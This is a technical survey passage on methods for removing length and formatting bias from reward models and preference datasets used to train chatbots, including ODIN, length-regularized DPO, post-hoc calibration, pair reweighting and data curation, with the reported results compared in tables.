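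If length is a sign of real quality, the bias expert will probably learn that too, and the developers will discard it with everything else that expert learned. The same could happen to markdown, since a small network can easily learn to recognize a bulleted list. Shen and colleagues didn't measure markdown, so it is unclear which expert would learn it.

### Two scores from one network

*ODIN* (2024) makes the division explicit by giving the reward model the length of each answer during training. One network reads the answer and produces two scores, a quality score Q and a length score L. Only their sum has to predict the label:

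ranking loss = −log logistic( Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected) )

This loss alone would leave the network free to put the preference for length in either score. ODIN therefore adds a second loss, calculated over all the answers in a training batch:

length loss = | correlation of Q with length | − correlation of L with length

This loss is smallest when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. Each score is a weighted sum of features inside the network, and a third loss penalizes overlap between the two sets of weights to keep the scores from using the same features. The network could minimize this third loss by setting the quality weights to zero, so the researchers fix the norm of each set. After training the reward model, they discard L and train the chatbot on Q alone.

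The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In the test data, the chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
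| Accuracy when the chosen answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length nearly disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But the last two rows show that ODIN still favours longer answers. It picks the longer answer in 82.4% of the pairs where people chose the longer one, and in 54.6% of the pairs where people chose the shorter one. Overall, it picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% in the human labels.

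ODIN measures the correlation between score and length across answers to many different prompts, so a score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. For example, a reward model might give low scores to every answer on a topic that calls for long answers. Those low scores can offset a preference for length among answers to the same prompt, bringing the overall correlation to zero. Training depends on the comparison within a prompt. A penalty on the correlation within each pair would be closer to what a style-controlled leaderboard removes.

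The evaluation of the trained chatbots is better designed than most. The researchers trained many chatbots with different settings, plotted their GPT-4 win scores against their average answer lengths, and compared the best score each method achieved at each length. At every average length above 210 tokens, ODIN scored higher than ordinary reward models, even when those were used with a length penalty during reinforcement learning. Eight students also compared chatbots with matched average answer lengths on 60 prompts, and preferred ODIN's answers. On four benchmarks with correct answers, the ODIN chatbots and the ordinary ones differed by less than a point.

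ODIN's constraint is the same whatever the reason length predicts the label. If complete answers tend to be longer, a reward that correctly values completeness will be correlated with length, and the length loss will push the network to give completeness too little weight. ODIN doesn't treat markdown separately, so a list could still raise the quality score as long as the score's overall correlation with length stays near zero. The researchers leave other such biases to future work.

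### A length term in the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to divide in two. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start instead from the goal of the training. The chatbot should maximize the reward minus a charge of α for every token. The usual derivation of DPO then leads to the ordinary formula with one extra term:

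log-odds that the chosen answer wins = β · [ log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected ] + α · [ length of chosen − length of rejected ]

An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and α is a frozen style coefficient, measured per token. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already explains part of the label, so the pair has less influence on the chatbot. With α at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival starts with log-odds of 0.5, and the pair's weight in the first training step is 0.38, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. The length term reweights the pairs without changing the dataset, and the weights shift during training.

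Park and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using two datasets in which chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages are 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers were only a little longer than before DPO.

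At the same β, the length term made no significant difference to the win rate, which GPT-4 judged against the datasets' chosen answers. Raising β also keeps answers short, but it limits everything the chatbot learns. When their answers were equally long, chatbots trained with the length term and a low β had better win rates than those trained with ordinary DPO and a high β, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. This comparison avoids the circularity of a length-controlled win rate.

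Park and colleagues also examined DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio. It had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained chatbots wrote, with or without the length term. A correction can therefore look complete on the preference pairs and still leave a preference for length in the answers that matter during training.

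Park and colleagues set α by hand, to values between 0.005 and 0.5. As with any frozen length term, too large a value makes the chatbot too brief. The derivation works for any measurable penalty, so a developer could also penalize each bold passage or list item. However, Park and colleagues tested only length, and they note that their method needs an explicit measure of whatever it penalizes.

DPO may also favour longer answers for a reason unrelated to the labels. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and changes how the loss calculates an answer's likelihood. It reports better performance with answers that are 10–40% shorter. A style coefficient estimated from the labels would not capture this effect,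 which arises in the loss.

### Subtracting a curve from finished scores

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* comes closest to what a leaderboard does. It takes a finished reward model, estimates how its scores vary with length, and subtracts the estimate, with no retraining and no new labels. The simplest version averages the rewards of all answers of about the same length. The preferred version uses local regression, which has four steps:

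1. Score a large set of answers and record the length of each one in characters.
2. For each length, take the answers nearest to it in length and fit a straight line of reward against length. Closer answers count for more, so an answer halfway to the edge of the group has 67% of full weight.
3. Give less weight to answers whose rewards are far from the fitted line, then fit again. Repeat this a few times.
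4. Subtract the line's value at each answer's length from that answer's reward.

Together, the local lines form a curve that can bend wherever the data do. Suppose the average reward is 1.0 for answers of 500 characters and 1.8 for answers of 1,500 characters. A long answer with a reward of 2.0 would ordinarily beat a short one with 1.5. Calibration subtracts the average for each length, which leaves the long answer with 0.2 and the short one with 0.5, so the short one wins.

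The constraint is an explicit assumption that, averaged over many pairs, the true difference in quality between two answers is zero whatever their lengths. If longer answers really do tend to be better, the assumption is false, and the curve counts that difference in quality as an effect of length. Like a style-only baseline, the curve also includes the advantage of better chatbots when those chatbots write more.

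The researchers recognize that the assumption can fail. If every prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, for example, length and quality would be related. So they let the user multiply the curve by a constant, γ, before subtracting it. Setting γ to 0.5 removes half of the association with length, but the user can't determine the right value from the scores.

#### Accuracy on RewardBench

The researchers applied four corrections to 33 reward models. The table gives the change in RewardBench score, in points.

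| Correction | Average | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.001 per character | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local average | +2.29 | +8.34 | −2.73 |
| Local regression | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then local regression | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

The headline gain of 3.11 points comes from combining the regression with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty alone achieves most of that, and its average gain rose to 2.75 points when the researchers put all the reward models on a common scale and chose the best penalty. The regression's main practical advantage is that it adapts to each reward model's scale. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character has no visible effect on a reward model whose scores run into the hundreds, but can overwhelm one whose scores span a few points.

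Some of the gain reflects RewardBench's bias toward shorter answers. Local regression reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, close to the zero that neutrality requires. But RewardBench scores were highest with γ at 1.4, when the reward models had come to prefer shorter answers. That preference can raise scores on RewardBench because the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, so the higher scores would be a poor reason to choose 1.4 for training.

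The same method can calibrate for markdown instead of length, which gave an average gain of 1.86 points. Calibrating for both gave a gain of 2.58 points, less than for length alone. The researchers suggest this is because length and markdown overlap and because their regression gives equal weight to a given difference in either. RewardBench wasn't designed to detect a bias toward markdown, so RM-Bench's Hard split would be a better test.

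#### Re-ranking 184 chatbots

The researchers also used eight reward models as judges on AlpacaEval. Each model scored the answers of 184 chatbots to the benchmark's 805 instructions, and the researchers ranked the chatbots by win rate before and after calibration. They then compared these rankings with several leaderboards. The table averages the published rank correlations over the eight reward models.

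| Compared with | Original rewards | After local regression |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot Arena, February 2024 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Calibration raises agreement with the Arena's August ranking by an average of 0.01 if the Arena's scores are unadjusted and 0.07 if the Arena has adjusted them for length. For two of the eight reward models, calibration lowered agreement with the unadjusted August ranking. Most of the apparent improvement in August therefore comes from the Arena's length adjustment. That adjustment can't explain the large gain against the February ranking, which was unadjusted and covered fewer chatbots. The calibrated rankings agree better with human votes in some comparisons, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on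 which chatbots are in the list.

Calibration also made the win rates harder to manipulate. In Dubois and colleagues' test with concise, standard and verbose prompts, local regression reduced the normalized variation in win rate for these reward models from 21–38% to 9–12%, about the same as for AlpacaEval's own length control. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, the calibration does not require information about which chatbot wrote an answer or which instruction it belongs to.

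#### Training chatbots on calibrated rewards

The training test paired each of two chatbots, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with each of two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. Each chatbot gave five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. Calibrating the 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The benchmark column is an average over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

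| Chatbot and reward model | Rewards used | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (characters) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, FsfairX | Original | 41.8 | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| | Fixed penalty | 50.0 | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| | Local regression | 51.4 | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3, GRM | Original | 41.0 | 2,438 | 60.9 |
| | Fixed penalty | 48.4 | 1,996 | 62.1 |
| | Local regression | 50.5 | 1,858 | 61.8 |
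| Gemma 2, FsfairX | Original | 62.8 | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| | Fixed penalty | 67.5 | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| | Local regression | 69.5 | 1,798 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2, GRM | Original | 63.2 | 2,106 | 55.3 |
| | Fixed penalty | 66.3 | 1,426 | 57.3 |
| | Local regression | 70.5 | 1,780 | 58.3 |

Local regression raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original rewards and by 1 to 4 points over the fixed penalty. These figures are the most at risk of circularity, because both the rewards and the win rates are corrected for length.

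The benchmark scores don't have that problem. Before DPO, Llama 3 averaged 62.7 and Gemma 2 averaged 63.7, and every version of the training lowered those averages. Local regression made the drop 0.9 to 3.0 points smaller, and the fixed penalty did nearly as well. At least in these four cases, chatbots trained to write less did not score worse on tests with right answers than those trained on the original rewards. One possible reason is that the pairs selected using the original rewards often differed mainly in length, so training on them taught the chatbots little and pulled them away from what they already did well.

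Such results may not carry over to other chatbots or reward models, as the loss of accuracy in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shows.

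## Reweighting, filtering and rewriting the preference pairs

Developers can correct the preference pairs instead of the reward. They can drop some pairs, reweight others, reverse labels or add new pairs, and then train an ordinary reward model on the result.

### Early attempts to balance length

Singhal and colleagues tried several of these changes in 2023, after measuring how much reinforcement learning depended on answer length. They trained chatbots on three datasets with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the rise in reward came from higher scores at similar length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from longer answers.

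They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to the original's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Chatbots trained with the learned reward models did about as well, at 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may themselves have favoured longer answers, which would inflate both sets of results.

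Singhal and colleagues balanced a dataset by grouping the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. They then discarded surplus pairs at random so that, for example, the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it was 20 tokens shorter. Balancing weights achieve the same balance but lose less data. In a group of 100 pairs where the chosen answer is longer in 60 and shorter in 40, discarding leaves 80 pairs, while weighting gives an effective sample size of 96.

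They also tried two other changes to the data. One kept only the pairs, about half, on which an earlier reward model made low-confidence predictions. The other added pairs that matched a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, followed by the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
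|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on two datasets but lowered accuracy on all three by 7 to 9 points. Part of that loss is unavoidable because the held-out labels also favour longer answers, so a reward model that doesn't use length can't predict them as well. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, so it had learned little else that predicts the labels.

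On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing ensures that longer answers win half the time, but a reward model can still reward other features that correlate with length. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward models kept low confidence on most of them. Where confidence became high, the models mostly scored the longer answer higher, including when it was the wrong one. A few easy pairs may therefore teach a reward model to prefer length even when the dataset as a whole is balanced.

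The next table shows results for the chatbots the researchers trained with these reward models. Each cell gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against the chatbot trained on all the pairs.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| All pairs | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
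| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

Stack Exchange provides the best evidence for balancing. The chatbot's answers were shorter after PPO than before, and judges still preferred them, even though those judges may favour longer answers. On RLCD, the balanced reward model produced a worse chatbot. None of the changes to the data helped on all three datasets.

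Changing the reinforcement learning instead was less successful. On WebGPT, tripling the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but average reward fell from 0.25 to −0.06. Rescaling the rewards gave 128 tokens and a reward of −0.05, and leaving long answers out of training gave 127 tokens and −0.13. All three rewards were still higher than the −0.45 measured before PPO. These changes had much less effect on Stack Exchange, where rescaling and the tripled penalty shortened answers by only 7 or 8 tokens. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked only on RLCD, where it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72 and reward from 5.5 to 5.2. On the other two datasets, training with the length penalty did not raise the reward.

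### Adding pairs in which style can't help

Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that weakened the link with length on every dataset without lowering accuracy. For a given prompt, Singhal and colleagues labelled the rejected answer as better than an answer chosen for a different prompt, since even a poor answer is better than one that responds to another question. These pairs made the dataset 25% larger.

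The added pairs can't have worked mainly by balancing length. Even if the longer answer won exactly half of them, its share of wins on WebGPT would fall only from 55.7% to 54.6%. More likely, they taught the reward model to detect whether an answer addresses the prompt, which is useful and easy to learn.

*RRM* (2024), short for "robust reward model", develops this idea with a causal argument. It distinguishes signals that depend on the prompt from "context-free artifacts", such as length or formatting, that don't. Its method compares answers to a prompt with random answers to other prompts, and it reports more accurate reward models and better chatbots. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models on added examples designed to fool them, also found RRM's method effective.

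In a simple version, answer A belongs to one prompt and answer B to another. The dataset includes the pair under both prompts, with A preferred for the first and B for the second. The longer answer therefore wins once and loses once. Differences in markdown, tone and features that nobody has measured cancel in the same way, whereas a regression adjusts only for the covariates that the analyst lists.

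However, a reward model learns little from such pairs except relevance to the prompt. A padded answer that stays on the subject is still preferred to an answer to another prompt, so the added pairs don't directly discourage padding. *RRM* leaves to future work both filtering the added pairs and matching the artifacts of the two answers in each pair.

Counterfactual augmentation targets padding more directly. A developer makes two versions of an answer that differ only in style and labels them a tie. According to Wang and colleagues, Moya and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified setting that preference training learns spurious features, and that adding such ties reduces this effect without harming what the model learns about real quality.

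These ties supply information that the original votes lack. In the earlier invented example, an extra unit of length added 0.25 to the log-odds of winning, 0.10 from padding and 0.15 from completeness. Ties between padded and unpadded versions move the 0.10 towards zero and leave the 0.15 unchanged, whereas balancing weights would remove the whole 0.25.

The correction is gradual, however. If padding alone wins 60 of 100 votes and the developer adds 100 ties, each counted as half a win, padding's win rate falls to 55% and its log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.20. The method also relies on the rewriter changing only style. If a language model fixes a mistake while padding an answer, the resulting pair should not be labeled a tie.

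### Weighting pairs by their effect on a benchmark

Weighting requires no new pairs, but the developer has to decide how much each existing pair should count. In patterning, Wang and colleagues base the weights on how each pair affects a benchmark. The method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model. In the main experiment this was Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork reward data.
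2. Make many slightly altered copies of the trained network by adding random noise while continuing to train it gently. Record each copy's loss (its average error) on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits.
3. Calculate how the loss on each pair varies with the loss on each split. If copies that do better on a pair also do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard.
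4. Choose a target for the three splits, and find the smallest set of changes to the weights that should achieve it.
5. Train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

The estimate in the third step, called a susceptibility, is a covariance across the altered copies:

susceptibility = −covariance( loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss )

It predicts how the loss on a split would change if the pair were given slightly more weight. The main target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The researchers chose it after trying several targets and strengths.

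When a pair's weight came out negative, Wang and colleagues reversed its label and used the weight's absolute value. They did this for 5.3% of pairs, or about 3,900, and describe the rule as a heuristic. Reversing a label is not quite equivalent to applying a negative weight. If the reward model already favours the originally chosen answer at odds of 10 to 1, the reversed label pushes against that preference ten times as strongly as the negative weight would.

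The table gives the accuracy of the retrained reward models, averaged over five runs. The second target consists of fifteen goals, one for each of five kinds of prompt on each of the three splits.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

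With the three-part target, accuracy fell almost as much on Easy as it rose on Hard. The fall was partly intended, because the target included a higher loss on Easy. The gap between the two splits, which measures how much the reward model relies on style, shrank from 2.26 to 0.76 in log-odds. But the new reward model was no better at recognizing a correct answer, since its accuracy on Normal, where style is equal, fell by 1.5 points.

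The changes also differed greatly by subject. Accuracy on Hard more than doubled on chat prompts, from 29.9% to 65.9%, but hardly changed on code, from 29.1% to 29.4%.

The weights correlate only weakly with the difference in word count (−0.23), so a linear fit on length explains only about 5% of their variation. Their correlations with bullets, numbered lists and headers were weaker still, and almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. The weights therefore seem to act on markdown mainly through its association with length, although RM-Bench varies both.

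The weights also depend on where a pair came from. Skywork combines several datasets, including OffsetBias, which was designed to counter a preference for style. In one OffsetBias pair, the prompt asks for a way to reduce water pollution. The chosen answer is a single relevant sentence, and the rejected one is a long, formatted list about air pollution. OffsetBias pairs got an average weight of 1.05, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

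A larger part of Skywork, Magpie Ultra, pairs answers from a trained chatbot with answers from a model not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers found these pairs reasonable, and the pairs improved accuracy overall. But they helped more on Easy than on Hard, and they got an average weight of 0.92. Choosing weights to reduce bias can therefore also reduce the influence of sound labels.

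### Weighting by length alone

Wang and colleagues also retrained the reward model with weights based only on the difference in word count, to check whether a simpler rule would work as well. This rule resembles the leaderboards' correction more closely than patterning does. The next table compares single runs, so its RewardBench 2 scores aren't comparable with the five-run averages above.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
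|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, three-part target | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

Weighting by length alone raised accuracy on Hard by 30.0 points, but the reward model then did worse on Easy than on Hard because it had learned to prefer the plainer answer. It also lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5 for patterning. For each point gained on Hard, it lost about two and a half times as much on RewardBench 2 as patterning did.

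The result looks bad for simple length corrections, but the weights were extreme. Let ζ be the number of standard deviations by which a pair's length difference (the chosen answer's word count minus the rejected one's) exceeds the average. The formula was

weight = 0.966 − (0.563 / 0.228) · ζ = 0.966 − 2.47 · ζ

where 0.966 and 0.563 are the mean and standard deviation of the patterning weights and 0.228 is the size of their correlation with length. The researchers applied it only where ζ lay between −1 and 1, and gave all other pairs a weight of one.

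The weight is −1.50 at ζ = 1 and 3.44 at ζ = −1. It turns negative once ζ passes 0.39, so under the rule for negative weights, a modest length advantage is enough to reverse a label. The patterning weights fall by only 0.13 on average for each standard deviation of length, so the length-only weights are about 19 times as sensitive to length.

Balancing weights are much milder. They are never negative, and for a 60–40 split they stay between 0.83 and 1.25. The experiment therefore shows that a severe length correction is harmful, but not that a moderate one is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the rule and that a gentler version might give a stable trade-off.

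### How the correction affected refusals

Patterning with the three-part target reduced accuracy most on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response is to help rather than refuse. On the Easy split, accuracy for these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and the method had reversed the labels of 27% of them. Almost all came from WildGuard, a safety dataset in which many prompts are harmless requests phrased suspiciously.

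The researchers reset these weights to one, which changed fewer than 3% of all the weights, and retrained. Accuracy on the harmless prompts rose to 83.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The gain on Hard grew slightly, to 14.6 points, so the correction was not weakened, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4.

The refusal pairs are a real example of the completeness objection. A helpful answer is nearly always longer than a refusal, so length correlates with quality in these pairs. Other pairs with a similar length ratio but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, and the researchers attribute about 60% of the reduction for the refusal pairs to length. Any scheme that gives less weight to wins by longer answers would also penalize the refusal pairs.

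The fifteen-part target avoided most of the problem because it set separate goals for harmless and harmful prompts. Accuracy on harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points on Easy, and the correlation between weights and length fell to almost zero. But this target reversed 18.1% of all labels and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

### Reusing the weights

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, so Wang and colleagues tested whether other models could use the same weights. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points, for the three-part target.

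| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models but had little effect on Llama. They seem to reflect how Gemma models learn from the data as well as the bias in the data. Weights from a style regression would be the same for every model, so they would be easy to reuse but couldn't account for differences in how models learn.

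RM-Bench provided both the target and the main test in all these experiments, so the gains on Hard may overstate the improvement on other data. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and strength. They also didn't train a chatbot with any of the reward models.

### Suppressing features inside the reward model

Wang and colleagues compare patterning with *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses the reward model's internal features that respond to markdown whenever it scores an answer, without changing the pairs or the training. *SteerRM* finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

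*SteerRM* tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The largest gain on Hard in the main tests was 10.3 points, with a loss of 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal. When it used examples from RM-Bench itself to identify the markdown features, the best gain was 13.2 points, close to patterning's 14.2. On RM-Bench, the method loses less Easy accuracy than patterning for each point gained on Hard, and it requires no retraining.

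This method needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and these are available for only some open models. It also targets markdown, whereas the patterning weights are more closely related to length. Wang and colleagues list no RewardBench 2 scores for it, so any loss of performance on other data is harder to compare.

### Curating a much larger dataset

The highest RM-Bench scores that Wang and colleagues cite come from collecting more data and filtering it. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models, used both people and AI models to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The table compares two models from this series with a larger one from the previous series.

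| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous series, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Unlike patterning, curation is associated with higher accuracy on all three splits. The large improvement on Normal suggests that the new reward models are much better at recognizing correct answers. They still rely on style to some extent. In log-odds, the gap between Easy and Hard is about 1.6 for both V2 models, compared with 2.4 for the older model and 0.76 for the patterned Gemma model. *One Bias After Another* also found persistent biases in a group of reward models that included this series.

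The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the models differ in size, base model and amount of training data. Few developers could collect so many pairs in any case. Wang and colleagues suggest using patterning in addition to curation, though they tested it only on the older and smaller Skywork dataset.

### Learning the weights from a trusted dataset

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general way to weight pairs that doesn't require a list of biases. A developer supplies a small set of reliable pairs, and the method adjusts the weights of the pairs in a much larger dataset so that the reward model does well on the reliable ones.

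All weights start at one. The method trains the reward model for part of a run, typically a tenth, then calculates how a small change in each pair's weight during that stretch would have changed the loss on the trusted set. It raises the weights of pairs for which more weight would have reduced the loss, lowers the others, and resumes training. After several complete runs, the weights can be frozen and used to train other models.

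In one experiment, Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. The trusted set held 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified people or checked against known answers. With equal weights, the loss on separate test pairs of the same kind was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 expected from a coin toss. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, which corresponds to a rise from 51.5% to 57.3% in the typical probability given to the correct label.

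A developer could also use the trusted pairs as ordinary training data. Driss and colleagues tested this with several amounts of trusted data and always got the best results by reserving 250 pairs to set the weights and training on the rest.

The method can cope with poor labels, a problem that balancing by style can make worse. When the researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or deliberate manipulation, the weights of those votes fell during training. In another test, they combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model whose verdicts matched the human ones 68% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture did no better than the human votes alone, but with learned weights it did better than either source alone.

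Overfitting to the trusted set is a risk. When that set was 3,000 expert-level Arena votes, the first few adjustments improved the test results, but later ones overfitted.

#### Selection can create a new length bias

Driss and colleagues also tested methods that score each pair by its estimated effect on the trusted set and keep only the best. They checked whether the shorter answer was chosen as often in the selected pairs as in the full dataset, where it was chosen 40.3% of the time. The table shows the results when each method kept 10% of the pairs.

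| Selection method | Chosen answer is shorter | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.74 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 1.76 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 1.02 |

TracIn turned a moderate preference for longer answers into a strong preference for shorter ones. (The paper's main text says the skew is towards longer answers, but the counts in its appendix show the opposite.) All three losses are higher than random guessing would give, so the reward models were often confidently wrong. When the methods kept 90% of the pairs, the balance of lengths returned almost to normal and the losses fell to between 0.62 and 0.64.

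The researchers caution that this audit doesn't prove the length imbalance caused the poor results. Influence functions had the highest loss despite a much smaller imbalance than TracIn. The audit also doesn't cover the learned weights, so it is unclear whether they reduce a preference for length or improve the reward model in other ways.

#### A formula for the weights

Weights fitted separately to each pair can't be applied to new pairs, so Driss and colleagues also fitted a formula that calculates a pair's weight from an embedding (a numerical summary) of the prompt and both answers. The formula, which has 4,609 parameters, did about as well as separate weights. It was fitted using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but it also improved models with up to 7 billion and worked on votes it had not been fitted to.

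A developer could use the same approach with style covariates in place of the embedding. This would resemble a style regression, except that the trusted pairs would determine how much to correct for length. If longer answers were better on the trusted set, the formula should not penalize them, whereas balancing weights would penalize them regardless. The approach would work only if the trusted labels were free of the same bias.

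### What each method needs and costs

The methods differ most in what determines the size of the correction. The last column of the table is only a rough guide, because the researchers used different tests.

| Method | What sets the size of the correction | Main requirement | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding pairs to balance length | The labels | Answer lengths | 7 to 9 points lower on held-out labels |
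| Adding mismatched pairs | The number of pairs added | The existing dataset | 0 to 3 points higher on held-out labels |
| Weighting by length alone | A formula chosen in advance | Answer lengths | 9.4 points lower on RewardBench 2 |
| Patterning | A benchmark that varies style | About 2,000 GPU-hours for a 9B model | 1.4 or 4.3 points lower on RewardBench 2 |
| *SteerRM* | The features suppressed | A sparse autoencoder for the model | 0.2 points lower on Normal in its best case |
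| Large-scale curation | Human and AI reviewers | Tens of millions of pairs | Higher on all RM-Bench splits, without a matched control |
| Learned weights | A trusted dataset | A few thousand reliable pairs | Better on the trusted kind of prompt |

The two methods that use only answer lengths had the largest losses. The others all use information from outside the original votes, such as a benchmark, new pairs or more reliable labels. This fits the argument that one can't tell from votes alone how much of longer answers' advantage is undeserved, although the length-only weights were too extreme to be a fair test.

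None of these experiments fits a leaderboard's regression to a training set and then trains a reward model or chatbot on the corrected pairs. Singhal and colleagues have the closest aim, since they equalize wins by longer and shorter answers, but they estimate no style coefficient. Wang and colleagues use a formula with a length coefficient, but they derive it from the patterning weights, not the labels. The Arena's regression also controls for which chatbot wrote each answer, and neither of these tests does.

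In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose the weights to make a reward model rank chatbots in the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit to the votes. Over nine tests on chatbots left out of the fitting, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. A developer could use the style-controlled ranking as the target instead, which would bring the leaderboard's correction into training without a separate decision about every pair. But the target involves only each chatbot's average reward, so a reward model could match the ranking and still prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.
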